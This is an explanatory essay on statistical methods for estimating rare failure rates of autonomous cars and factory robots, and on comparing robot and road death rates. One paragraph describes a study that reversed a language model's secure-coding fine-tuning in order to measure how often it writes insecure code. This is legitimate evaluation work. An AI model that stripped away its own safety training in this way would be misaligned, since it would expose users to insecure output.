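A simulated car can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone, so a tester can count failures instead of extrapolating from near misses. But if the simulation is realistic, failures are as rare in it as they are on the road. Some methods make dangerous situations more common in the simulation and then adjust the estimated failure rate to correct for the change. These methods can cut the number of runs needed by a factor of thousands, but they can't correct for anything the simulation leaves out.

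### What plain simulation costs

In plain Monte Carlo simulation, the tester draws conditions as often as they occur in reality and counts the failures. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the approximate number of runs this takes:

runs = 1 / (p × ε²)

Here p is the probability of failure in one run, and ε is the standard error as a fraction of p. If p is one in a million, estimating it with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 million runs, of which about 100 end in failure. Being 95% confident that the estimate is within 10% of p takes about 384 million runs.

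Researchers at the University of Michigan took about 936 hours on rented servers to simulate some 3,500 laps of a test track. At that rate, simulating 100 million laps would take about 3,000 years.

Liu and Feng call this problem the curse of rarity and show that it affects training as well as testing. If only one data point in a million contains useful information about danger, then under some simplifying assumptions, a learning step that uses all the data has at least a million times the variance of one that uses only the useful points. The problem gets worse as cars improve, because halving the failure rate doubles the number of runs needed to measure it.

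### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then reweights the results. If conditions x have probability p(x) in reality and q(x) in the simulation, a failure under those conditions has the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of all failures, divided by the number of runs.

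Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in one run in 100,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in a tenth of those runs, so the true failure probability is one in a million. If a tester samples this hazard at 1,000 times its true rate, it occurs in 1% of runs, and 100,000 runs include about 1,000 hazards and 100 failures. The tester weights each failure by 1/1,000 to correct for the oversampling, so the estimate is 100 × 0.001 / 100,000, or one in a million. The standard error is 10%, as before, with a thousandth of the runs.

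Importance sampling often saves less in complex traffic. When a tester changes the probability of several events in the same run, the weights multiply, so some failures can have weights thousands of times larger than others. A few failures with large weights then make up most of the total. Liu and Feng note that importance sampling can become severely inefficient for this reason.

### When the tester never draws one kind of failure

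Suppose the same car also fails when low sun hides a traffic light, which adds four failures per million runs and brings the true total to five. If the tester's simulation never includes low sun, the estimate stays at one per million with a standard error of 10%. More runs would reduce the standard error but would not correct the estimate.

Drawing low sun at its natural frequency doesn't help much either. The chance that 100,000 runs include no low-sun failure is 67%, and in that case the estimate is again one per million. If one occurs, it has a weight of about 1 and raises the estimate to about 11 per million. The average over many such tests would be correct, but most tests would give a figure that is far too low and seems precise.

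Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove that this can happen even in a simple case. A system fails if a normally distributed number is above a high limit or below a low one, and the tester concentrates the simulation around the high limit. If the limits are 4 standard deviations above the mean and 3 below it, the true failure probability is 0.14%, but the simulation will almost always give about 0.003%. The spread of the results, which is the usual check, doesn't reveal the error.

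Arief and colleagues suggest estimating an upper limit on the probability of failure instead. They train a neural network to draw a boundary that encloses every failure, then estimate the probability that conditions fall inside it. This works if the system also fails under any conditions more extreme than those that make it fail. That assumption is reasonable for some hazards, since a car that hits a vehicle cutting in 10 metres ahead would also hit one cutting in 5 metres ahead at the same speed, but it is less reasonable for a software bug that depends on one particular arrangement of cars.

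Researchers can measure this error directly in language models, because they can run a model enough times to count even quite rare failures. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a model trained to avoid writing certain kinds of insecure code. They reversed the effect of that training until the failures became common, then reweighted the results to estimate the original rate. In one task, the altered model never produced the failing programs that the original model wrote, and the reweighted estimate was about 77 times too low. In another, a single rare failure made the estimate 11 times too high. Extending the trend in the failure rate back to the original model worked better in such cases. Across all tasks, 37 of 41 estimates made this way were within a factor of three of the direct count, at rates down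 to a few in 100,000. Reweighting was usually more accurate when the altered model produced nearly all the forms of failure. The tests covered only one fairly small model and short pieces of code. Reichherzer and colleagues think a related method by Angell and colleagues, which steers a model's internal activity, may produce forms of failure that theirs misses.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches a rare event through a chain of less rare ones. The tester runs the simulation and keeps the 10% of runs in which the car came closest to a crash. Small random changes to these runs produce new ones that are at least as dangerous, and the tester again keeps the closest 10%. The failure probability is the product of the shares kept:

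P(failure) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(failure | last step)

Six steps, each with a probability of 0.1, reach an event with a probability of one in a million. *SCARCE* (2026), which builds on this method, explains that the computation needed grows with the logarithm of 1/P, where P is the event's probability, rather than with 1/P. If all the runs were independent, about 5,400 per step, or 32,400 in total, would give a standard error of 10%. The real number is higher because each new run resembles the one it came from.

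Unlike extreme value extrapolation, subset simulation continues all the way to contact, so the tester doesn't have to assume how near misses turn into crashes. But it can miss a kind of failure. If the closest 10% of runs all involve pedestrians, the later steps will mostly produce more pedestrian encounters and may never reach the low-sun failure. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) describes how runs can get trapped in one region, and proposes choosing the steps to keep runs in several directions.

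Subset simulation, like extrapolation from near misses, doesn't work for failures that give no warning. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that asked engineers about such methods, found that some already use similar techniques to test driving systems. They said a key limitation was the large number of variables in a traffic scene.

### Adaptive stress testing

A tester who wants to fix failures may care more about finding them than about measuring their rate. But finding any failure at all is of little use, because one is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for anyone to react. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most likely path to a failure. A learning algorithm controls disturbances such as sensor noise or the movements of other road users. It receives a reward for causing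 a failure and a penalty for using unlikely disturbances.

The team used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, to look for likely ways two or three aircraft could nearly collide. They also searched for situations in which ACAS X failed but the older system it was replacing did not. Developers of driverless taxis could make the same comparison before releasing an update, to look for failures the previous version didn't have. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars. In its tests, deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose the disturbances, found likelier failures than the original search algorithm and did so more efficiently.

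Adaptive stress testing doesn't give a failure rate. The most likely path to failure may be one of millions, and its probability is a poor guide to their total probability. Finding no failure also doesn't prove that none exists.

| Method | Gives a failure rate? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | yes | needs too many runs when failures are rare |
| Importance sampling | yes | can miss a kind of failure and still look precise |
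| Subset simulation | yes | can get trapped near one kind of failure |
| Adaptive stress testing | no, only examples | cannot show that failures are absent |

Counting examples can also overstate their variety. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set with only four distinct scenarios. Another 48 differed from those four only in objects that did not affect how the car should drive.

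### Experiments with driving software

O'Kelly and colleagues simulated a two-kilometre stretch of the I-80 highway in California, with one automated car and five others that imitated recorded human drivers. They counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. They chose which conditions to sample using the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts the simulation toward the most dangerous runs so far. After these shifts, the other cars boxed in the automated car, and those behind it drove 20% faster.

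The table shows the estimated number of dangerous runs per million for a car that relied mainly on lidar, with standard errors.

| Method and number of runs | Strictest threshold | Loosest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, 1.3 million | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 1,860 ± 38 |
| Plain, 100,000 | 20 ± 14 | 1,850 ± 136 |
| Importance sampling, 100,000 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 1,640 ± 140 |

Importance sampling helped with the rarest events, where its runs were as informative as about 2.5 times as many plain simulation runs, but it didn't help with the more common ones. Its estimates were lower than those from plain simulation in seven of eight comparisons across two types of car. The comparisons overlap, so this could be chance, but the same pattern would be expected if importance sampling had partly missed some kind of dangerous event.

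Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, reported much larger reductions in the amount of simulation needed. They trained the surrounding cars to make dangerous moves when these mattered most. To get round the curse of rarity, they discarded the uneventful parts of the training data, which in one experiment made up 99.3% of all time steps. On 400 metres of simulated two-lane highway, they needed about 91,000 runs on average, compared with 190 million in natural traffic.

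The automated car crashed in 0.32% of runs in the hostile traffic and 0.000016% of runs in natural traffic. Each crash in the hostile traffic therefore has to count, on average, as only about one twenty-thousandth of a crash. After this correction, the two rates agreed. This is a good check but not a very precise one, because the natural-traffic rate comes from only about 37 crashes. One version of the training, which used only the traffic being generated at the time, gave a crash rate that was too low.

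The Michigan group used a similar method to assess Autoware, an open-source driving system. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests at Mcity, the university's test facility. One resembled a driving test and had 14 scenarios, each with dozens of cases. Autoware failed a scenario if it crashed in any case, and it passed six of the 14. It avoided pedestrians in all 50 cases at a marked crossing, but hit them in 26 of 33 cases where there was no crossing. When an oncoming car drifted into its lane, it crashed in all 51 cases.

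In the other test, the 3,500 simulated laps, the researchers made other drivers' dangerous moves up to 3,000 times more likely. After reweighting, Autoware had about three crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Plain simulation could measure a rate this high with a standard error of 10% in about 33,000 miles, so importance sampling was hardly needed. The result is therefore better evidence about Autoware than about how well the method would work on a much safer car.

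The laps also revealed a previously unknown bug. When another car edged into a small roundabout at one particular position, Autoware tried to change its path and got stuck. Its developers fixed the bug after the researchers reported it. The researchers excluded laps in which Autoware got stuck from the crash rate, so a tester who looked only at that rate would have missed the bug.

### Certifying a listed set of conditions

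A safety case often needs an upper limit on the failure rate as well as an estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026; University of California, Berkeley, and DNV) presents a method for calculating this limit. The tester starts with a set of conditions from which a simplified model predicts safe operation. The tester then fits a statistical model to predict where in this set the system fails in a more realistic simulation, draws some runs from that region and the rest from normal conditions, and calculates the limit from the weighted failures.

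Including normal conditions stops any single failure from having a very large weight. If 15% of runs come from the dangerous region and the other 85% from normal conditions, no weight can exceed 1/0.85, or about 1.18.

DNV presents the method as useful for autonomous vessels, drones and robots, but the paper tests it only on a simulated drone and a simulated car with adaptive cruise control. The drone had to keep its height between 0.92 and 1.5 metres. After a million runs, the method's upper limit on the drone's failure probability was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain simulation. The true value was about 1.37%. The statistical model had missed some of the failures, but the runs from normal conditions could still detect them.

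Both systems failed in about 1% of runs, so these tests don't show how the method performs on very rare failures. The formula suggests it would do poorly. At the paper's confidence level of 99.9999%, the method's upper limit on the failure rate after a million runs can't fall below about 4 in 100,000, even if none of them fail. Showing the rate is below one in a million would take at least 40 million runs. Plain simulation could show this with 14 million failure-free runs.

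### Why a simulated cell is easier to trust than a simulated street

A simulated failure rate applies to the real world only if each condition occurs as often in the simulation as in reality and the machine behaves the same way in both. O'Kelly and colleagues write that such a rate is meaningful only if the tester can estimate the distribution of road conditions and driver behaviour.

In a welding cell, production records show how far parts sit from their intended position, how often the clamp slips and how often someone opens the gate. A tester can use them to describe these conditions as a probability distribution, as Wiesbrock proposed for railways, and estimate by simulation how often the arm would hit a part. The operator can check the simulation by putting a crooked part in the real clamp and comparing what the arm does with its simulated behavior.

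Dietrich and colleagues' limit covers only the conditions in the tester's set. A fence and a fixed list of parts help keep conditions in the real cell within such a set, but a taxi company can't keep the conditions on a street within one.

People are hard to simulate, even in a robot cell. Many of the recorded robot deaths happened during maintenance, so even a precise simulation of normal production could leave out most of the danger to people.

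A simulation of road driving can't include kinds of event that nobody has modelled. Such an event has zero probability in every run, so weighting the runs can't recover it. A simulation could reproduce Waymo's collision, which happened after something hid a police officer from view, only if its designers had included officers directing traffic, objects that could hide them, and the rule that an officer's directions still apply when the officer is hidden.

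Suppose a simulation shows that the modelled kinds of failure cause one serious crash per 100 million miles. Suppose also that the cars have driven 10 million miles on real roads without a serious crash of any other kind. The zero-failure bound for those other kinds is 30 crashes per 100 million miles, so the total could be as high as 31. Driving more miles on real roads would change this upper limit far more than a better estimate of the modelled failures would.

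The missing kinds may still cause only a small share of crashes. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of autonomous vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that is typical, a simulation of ordinary traffic could cover most crashes while missing many kinds of crash. An assessor can use the unseen share from a road log to estimate what fraction of crashes the simulation misses.

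### Checking a simulated rate against field data

An assessor can check a simulated rate against the crash record, as with a forecast from near misses. If a simulation predicts four injury crashes over a fleet's next 20 million miles and the fleet has 12, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because a count that high would occur less than 0.1% of the time if the predicted rate were correct.

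The types of crash can show why the prediction was wrong. If every type is about three times as common as predicted, the simulated traffic may be too gentle or the simulated car may brake too well. If eight of the 12 crashes are of a type that never occurred in the simulation, the simulation is missing something. The total can also be right by accident. Suppose the simulation predicts eight rear-end crashes and two at junctions, but the fleet has three rear-end crashes and seven at junctions. Both totals are ten, but if the prediction were correct, seven or more junction crashes would happen only about 0.5% of the time.

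Liu and colleagues made both kinds of comparison for the human drivers in their simulation. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records, and the mix of crash types and locations was similar. But close agreement was expected, because they had adjusted how often simulated drivers fail to pay attention until the results matched those records. A stronger test would be to adjust the simulation to match one city and then predict the crashes in another.

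A simulation with realistic human drivers can still misrepresent the automated car. In the Mcity tests, the researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of surrounding objects, so it didn't have to recognise them from sensor data. Its crash rate therefore leaves out crashes caused by recognition errors, which may have contributed to Waymo's collisions with gates and chains. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that they reflect real-world failures.

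For a very safe machine, the best check of the simulation is impractical before release, because it requires the large real-world exposure that the simulation was supposed to replace. An assessor can check early how well the simulation predicts common events, such as hard braking, near misses and minor contacts. This is worthwhile, but the study of junctions in Leeds showed that a simulator can produce useful near misses and still get the crashes wrong.

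## Comparing the two settings, and the objections to doing so

One way to compare the two settings is to divide one failure rate by the other. This is easiest to try with deaths, because the United States counts them nationally both at work and on the roads, but the result depends mostly on a number that nobody has measured.

### A worked comparison of robot and road deaths

Layne counts deaths involving robots but doesn't give the number of robots in use. A United Nations survey reported by the Mail & Guardian found 103,515 in US factories in 2003. JARA's *Operational stock of industrial robots at year-end in selected countries*, a table from Japan's robot industry association, gives International Federation of Robotics figures of 234,245 for 2015 and 262,058 for 2017. If the stock grew steadily between 2003 and 2015 and was never above the 2003 level before that, the average for 1992 to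 2017 was at most just under 150,000. The true average was probably lower, which would make the death rate higher.

These figures cover only robots with manipulating arms, so they correspond to the 34 deaths that involved stationary robots. If each robot ran for 4,000 hours a year, or two shifts a day, the total is 26 × 150,000 × 4,000 = 15.6 billion robot-hours, which gives 2.2 deaths per billion robot-hours.

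For the roads, NHTSA lists 937,138 deaths and 68.7 trillion vehicle miles from 1994 to 2017, or 1.36 deaths per 100 million miles. An average speed of 30 mph is a fair assumption for converting miles to hours, since AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey* (2025) found that drivers covered 31.1 miles in 60.4 minutes a day in 2024. At that speed, the roads had about 410 deaths per billion vehicle-hours, nearly 190 times the factory rate.

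But a car with a driver always has a person within reach, and a robot in a fenced cell usually doesn't. If someone is within reach for 1% of a robot's operating time, the factory rate becomes about 220 deaths per billion hours of exposure, and the road rate is less than twice that.

The 1% is a guess, so it is worth trying other values:

| Share of operating time with a person within reach | Minutes per 16-hour day | Deaths per billion hours within reach |
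|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 | 1,090 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 440 (close to the road rate of 410) |
| 1% | 10 | 220 |
| 2% | 19 | 110 |
| 5% | 48 | 44 |

Whether an hour within a robot's reach is more dangerous than an hour of driving therefore depends on whether people spend more or less than about five minutes a day there. The running example of the welding cell uses 20 minutes a day, but that figure is also invented.

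The other assumptions matter less. If technicians spend 40 hours a year inside a cell, the rate per hour of exposure is the same whether the robot runs for 4,000 hours or 8,000. The robot counts are rough because some countries include simple machines that others leave out (*UN World Robot Statistics 1999*, 2000). But an error of a fifth in the count would change the rate by only about a fifth. Under the 1% assumption, chance alone could put the rate anywhere from about 150 to 300 deaths per billion hours. Using NIOSH's higher count of robot deaths would multiply the rate by 1.5 to 1.9.

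The rate may also have changed over the period. On the same assumptions, robots of all kinds killed 16 people in at most 4.6 billion hours between 1992 and 2002, and nine in about 4.7 billion between 2013 and 2017. The rate appears to have fallen by nearly half, but even if it had stayed constant, 16 or more of those 25 deaths would fall in the earlier period about 10% of the time. Both settings have changed since then. Layne's count of deaths ends in 2017, and the International Federation of Robotics' *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025) counts 393,700 robots in US factories. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) reports that road deaths fell to 1.02 per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, which works out to about 310 per billion vehicle-hours.

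Fences still matter, even though most of the gap disappears. Deaths per machine-hour equal the share of time that someone is within reach multiplied by the death rate during that time. On these assumptions, the fence and the automation together cut that share by a factor of 100, which reduces deaths even if going through the gate is about as dangerous as driving.

The cars in this comparison also had human drivers. Driverless taxis have not yet driven enough for the same calculation, since Waymo's 271 million miles amount to only about 9 million hours at 30 mph. Even if none of its crashes had been fatal, the zero-failure bound would be about 330 fatal crashes per billion hours, which is too high to establish whether an hour of driverless taxi driving is safer than an hour within a factory robot's reach.

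### No shared unit of exposure

Critics of such comparisons can point out that the result changes greatly with the unit. The table uses the same deaths throughout, except for the car-trip figure, which comes from 2024. For robots, it uses an assumed rate of one finished part a minute.

| Deaths per | Factory robots | Road traffic | Road rate divided by factory rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| million machines per year | 8.7 | 161 | 18 |
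| billion machine-hours | 2.2 | 410 | 190 |
| billion hours with a person within reach | 220 | 410 | 1.9 |
| billion tasks (parts or trips) | 0.036 | 170 | 4,700 |

Someone could make roads look terrible by measuring rates per task, or make robots look bad by measuring them per hour within reach, without falsifying anything. If we count people instead of vehicles, and cars carry 1.5 people on average, the road rate falls to about 270 deaths per billion occupant-hours.

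The best reply is that the decision being made usually determines the unit of comparison. A technician choosing between two jobs cares about the risk per hour at work. A factory owner deciding whether to automate a line needs deaths or injuries per part produced, for both the manual and the automated line. Sometimes systems in the two settings do the same job. A driverless metro and a driverless taxi both carry passengers across a city, so a transport planner can compare deaths per passenger-mile. Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that car travel is far more dangerous than mass transit, so robotaxis as safe as human-driven cars could still increase deaths by attracting passengers away from trains.

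The objection therefore rules out any general claim that one setting is "190 times safer", but not a comparison in a unit that fits a particular decision.

### Different rules for what counts

Even deaths are counted somewhat differently. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (NHTSA, 2026) explains that NHTSA's road total includes a death only if it happens within 30 days of a crash involving a motor vehicle on a trafficway. Layne used a census of work deaths, which includes only deaths from traumatic injuries related to work. That census would omit a visitor killed by a factory robot, while a courier killed in a crash could appear in both counts.

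Such differences probably change death counts by a few percent, but they matter far more for minor events. One site may log every unplanned stop, while another logs only injuries that need a doctor. Some harmful events in one setting have no counterpart in the other. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, many of which obstructed emergency crews, though Koopman and Widen note that nobody had definitively shown that these incidents injured anyone. By contrast, when a robot arm stops in its cell, the usual result is lost production.

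An assessor can deal with most of this by applying the stricter threshold to both sides. If one warehouse records every contact between a robot and a person and another records only those that need first aid, the assessor should count only first-aid cases at both. This makes the comparison less precise, because fewer events are left to count. Incidents in which emergency crews are obstructed need a separate count, because no crash threshold will include them.

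Different reporting rules are thus a serious objection to comparing minor incidents and a weak one to comparing deaths.

### The installation or the autonomy

The death rates above can't show whether the robot's controller is better than a human driver, or even whether autonomy helps, because they also reflect the safeguards in each setting. A robot cell has a fence, a gate switch, trained staff and a rule about cutting the power, and road traffic has barriers, traffic lights, airbags and ambulances.

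Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe how this can mislead even when both machines are cars, a problem they call a risk subsidy. Suppose automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than ordinary ones, but all the improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Switching on the automated driver might then make the car more dangerous, and the comparison with the average car would hide this.

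They cite an analysis by Goodall that found something similar in real cars with a driver-assistance feature. After adjustment, the estimated crash rate was 11% higher with the feature on than with it off. Yet the cars had a much better record than the US fleet, which on average lacked comparable safety equipment. A factory could make the same mistake if it replaced an old press with a robot cell and credited the robot with a reduction in injuries that came from a new light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the machine when someone breaks one.

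For many purposes the whole installation is what matters. An insurer pays for injuries whatever their cause, and a risk of injury matters as much to a worker whether it comes from a badly placed fence or from the software. The objection therefore doesn't affect a claim about the installation, though it rules out a claim about autonomy unless the other equipment was the same in both settings.

### Easy conditions

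Operators can make a machine look safe by giving it easy work. Koopman and Widen report that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road, state highways that aren't Interstates, is about five times the rate on its safest, the Pennsylvania Turnpike. A fleet that drove only on the turnpike would have about 80% fewer deaths per mile than drivers on those highways without driving any better.

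They list many other differences that could matter, including weather, light, the age of the car and whether the driver is drunk. Matching all of them would take detailed data on human drivers in each combination of conditions. A very large safety margin, perhaps tenfold, would make small mismatches unimportant, but Koopman and Widen point out that this holds the machine to a higher standard than being as safe as people. Waymo partly addresses the problem by adjusting its human benchmark for location.

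When an assessor compares controlled and open environments, though, the easy conditions are part of what they want to measure. An operator who fences a cell deliberately makes the robot's work easier. Adjusting statistically for the fence would remove the benefit that the comparison is supposed to find.

The operator should get credit only for restrictions that it can enforce. A pilot is supposed to keep an aircraft out of extreme weather, but Koopman and Widen argue that an autonomous system must enforce such limits itself. A fair record should therefore include failures outside the operational design domain, and also refused work. If a taxi service turns down the hardest 5% of trips, people may still make them in other cars, and the city's total risk then falls by less than the fleet's record suggests.

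### People who hide part of the failure tail

Some task failures never appear in an accident log because a person deals with them first. For example, a technician clears a jam before it damages anything, or a remote assistant tells a driverless taxi how to get past a fallen branch.

Koopman describes current robotaxi services as a hybrid of computer and human drivers. The computer does most of the driving, and people supply common sense in situations it can't handle. He rejects the companies' description of this help as optional advice, and argues that robotaxis are not yet viable for general use without it outside highly constrained conditions. For the hybrid to be safe, four things have to go right:

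1. The car has to know when to ask for help. If it is confidently wrong, nobody will be watching.
2. The assistant has to understand the situation, which may mean looking at what happened earlier. A live picture may not show whether a person on the ground was hit or tripped, or that the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.
3. The assistant needs enough time and enough control to solve the problem. A company may not allow its assistants to move a car remotely, for example.
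4. The assistant's answer has to be right, because the car often can't recognise a wrong one. Koopman calls for training, qualification and monitoring to keep dangerous mistakes rare.

Koopman and Widen describe a crash that illustrates the first condition. Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but also struck them. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian underneath it. It should not have moved until someone had established where the pedestrian was. The Waymo car in Austin failed on the fourth condition when it passed a school bus after an assistant gave it a wrong answer.

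An assessor could measure the success rate at each step among the cases that passed the previous step. With success rates of 95%, 98%, 97% and 99%, about 11% of the situations that needed help would still go wrong. Most of those might be harmless, but the individual percentages make the system look better than it is.

There may also be too few assistants to answer every request. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 taxis made a one-minute request every two hours, about eight assistants would be busy at any time. If a power cut raised the rate to one request per car every ten minutes, the fleet would need 100. Koopman says companies should plan for such surges, and for hurricanes and earthquakes they haven't yet experienced. More assistants won't help if the cars can't reach them. Koopman and Widen describe a mass stranding of robotaxis that was attributed to a concert overloading the mobile phone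 network, although the concert was not on the street where the cars stopped.

In a factory, the technicians who deal with a robot's failures are often the people it injures, so some failures that would otherwise stay hidden appear in the death count as maintenance accidents. A robotaxi's remote assistant works from an office, so the people hurt when the help fails are passengers and other road users, and successful help leaves no public record. Deaths and injuries are therefore a better guide to how often factory robots need human help than crash rates are for robotaxis.

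A taxi company can fairly reply that passengers care whether they arrive safely, not who solved the problem on the way. That answers the objection for the safety of the present service. But a hybrid's record is weak evidence of how the computer would perform alone, and it becomes unreliable if the company halves the number of assistants per car. An assessor needs the number of requests for help, how long the cars waited for answers, and how often the answers were wrong.

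### Workers, and people who never agreed to the risk

A factory technician is trained and paid, and usually has some legal right to compensation. A pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi may never have used one. Many people would accept a higher risk for the technician than for the pedestrian, so equal death rates would not make the two settings equally acceptable.

Consent is less clear-cut than this suggests. A technician under pressure to restart a line may have little choice about entering the cell, and the employer decides how good the fence is. Most pedestrians also benefit from road transport. Still, the technician's employer can retrain the technician, change the procedure or close the cell, while a pedestrian has no such relationship with a taxi company.

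The two settings differ in who dies. NHTSA's figures for 2024 include 8,553 deaths of people outside motor vehicles, mostly pedestrians and cyclists, which is 22% of all road deaths. Assuming an average speed of 30 mph, that is about 78 deaths per billion vehicle-hours. A closed robot cell admits no members of the public, so its rate for them should be close to zero, though Layne's data can't confirm this because the census covers only deaths at work. Correcting for exposure therefore closed most of the gap between the settings for people who choose to go near the machine, but none of it for people who never made that choice.

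Consent is a good reason to report workers, passengers and bystanders separately, and not to let a gain for one group cancel a loss for another. But it doesn't affect the number of deaths, so it doesn't justify rejecting an estimate.

### Averages that conceal who bears the risk

The same problem arises among road users. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines robotaxis whose passengers are never killed but which triple the risk to pedestrians. With the 2024 figures, if pedestrian deaths tripled and every other kind of road death disappeared, the total would fall from 39,254 to 21,240. The average would improve greatly, even though people who couldn't afford a robotaxi would be three times as likely to die while walking.

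A less extreme case has already happened with human drivers. Between 1994 and 2024, annual deaths among occupants of cars, trucks and buses fell from 31,998 to 24,473, while deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles rose from 6,398 to 8,553. The overall death rate per mile fell by 31%, so anyone who looked only at that rate would miss the rise in deaths outside vehicles.

Koopman and Widen call a shift of this kind risk transfer. They cite a European Commission report recommending that no category of road user face more harm, even if total harm falls. They also worry about where harm is concentrated. Of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 happened near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. By itself, this is weak evidence of unfair treatment because, as they acknowledge, the district is one of the busiest places in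 the country for emergency crews. Counts of robotaxi encounters with those crews in each district would settle the question.

Koopman proposes replacing the single average with several minimum requirements and says a vehicle must meet every one. It should do no more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles, add no substantial risk for any identifiable group, have no unresolved defect that would justify a recall, and follow the rules of the road unless it has a good reason not to.

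This is a better standard than a single average, but it is harder to test. If an assessor checks ten groups at 95% confidence and the machine is no worse for any of them, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one will look significantly different by luck. Smaller groups also have fewer injuries, so their confidence limits are wider. The assessor should name the groups before seeing the results and give an upper limit for each. Waymo's record already passes this kind of check for pedestrians as a whole, but its published figures can't yet show the same for a group as specific as children near schools.

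### Comparisons that survive

Several objections lose most of their force if the assessor compares less.

One good option is to follow the same system before and after its bounds change. Suppose a warehouse has eight contacts between robots and people in 20,000 hours, and then lets untrained temporary staff into the robot area. In the next 10,000 hours it has 15. The rate has risen by a factor of 3.75, with a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 8.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The machines, tasks and reporting rules are the same in both periods. Waymo's move onto freeways would allow a similar comparison if it published its freeway miles separately.

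The main danger is that something else, such as the software, changed at the same time. Operators also often tighten restrictions after an unusually bad month, when the next month would probably have been better anyway. An operator with several sites can avoid both problems by changing the restrictions at different sites at different times, in random order, and comparing the changed sites with those not yet changed.

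Comparing autonomous and manual work at one site is also sound, because both face the same weather, layout and managers. The Western Australian mine allowed such a comparison. Its staff didn't record the two kinds of truck in quite the same way, but the difference in injuries was too large for that to explain. Goodall's comparison of the same type of car with automation on and off has a similar advantage, though studies of this kind need to adjust for road type and traffic because drivers choose when to switch automation on. It is better to list accidents between an autonomous machine and a manual one separately, and to give a rate for the whole site as well, because assigning each accident to whichever side was at fault would hide any tendency of one machine to cause trouble for the other.

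When the settings are as different as a factory and a street, comparing the unseen share makes more sense than comparing failure rates. The unseen share is the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind, so it needs no unit of exposure. It also more closely reflects how the settings differ, which is in how much of the failure tail engineers have already seen.

The two logs must be sorted at the same level of detail. They must also contain the same number of failures, because the unseen share usually falls as a log grows. If a factory has 200 failures on record and a taxi fleet has 2,000, the assessor should draw 200 at random from the fleet's log, estimate the unseen share, repeat this many times, and average the estimates. Ecologists do the same when they compare the number of species at two sites. A machine with a low unseen share can still be dangerous, since it could keep injuring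 people in one familiar way.

### How to report a comparison

A reader should be able to redo the calculation with different assumptions. The table lists the information needed to do that and provides it for the comparison of robots and roads. That comparison would not be sufficient evidence for a safety claim.

| What to report | Robots and roads |
|---|---|
| What the claim is about | whole installations, since the cars had human drivers |
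| Raw counts and exposure, with dates | 34 deaths in 15.6 billion robot-hours, 1992–2017; 937,138 deaths in 68.7 trillion miles, 1994–2017 |
| Rule for counting an event | work deaths found by keyword; road deaths within 30 days |
| Assumptions | 150,000 robots, 4,000 hours a year, 1% of time within reach, 30 mph |
| Value at which the conclusion reverses | about 0.5% of time within reach |
| Conditions and versions | not fixed on either side |
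| Help from people | some maintenance deaths included; successful interventions unknown |
| Who was harmed | workers only for robots; all road users for cars |
| Unseen share | unknown for both |

The row most often missing is the value at which the conclusion reverses, although it takes only a few minutes to calculate. Here the conclusion reverses if the assumption is wrong by a factor of two, so the assumption's exact value matters. If it would have to be wrong by a factor of 50, readers could ignore arguments about the exact value.

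Some signs of a bad comparison are visible without any calculation:

- It gives a percentage but no counts.
- It has measured exposure for one side and a guess for the other, and doesn't say so.
- It leaves out accidents that were somebody else's fault. Koopman and Widen give the example of a robotaxi fleet that other drivers hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars, without the robotaxis ever getting the blame. They recommend showing that both at-fault crashes and all crashes are below the human rate.
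- The human benchmark includes roads, weather or old vehicles that the machine never has to deal with.
- The unit changes between one report and the next, or the period begins just after a serious accident.
- It describes a system as fully autonomous and never mentions the people who repair it, restart it or answer its questions.
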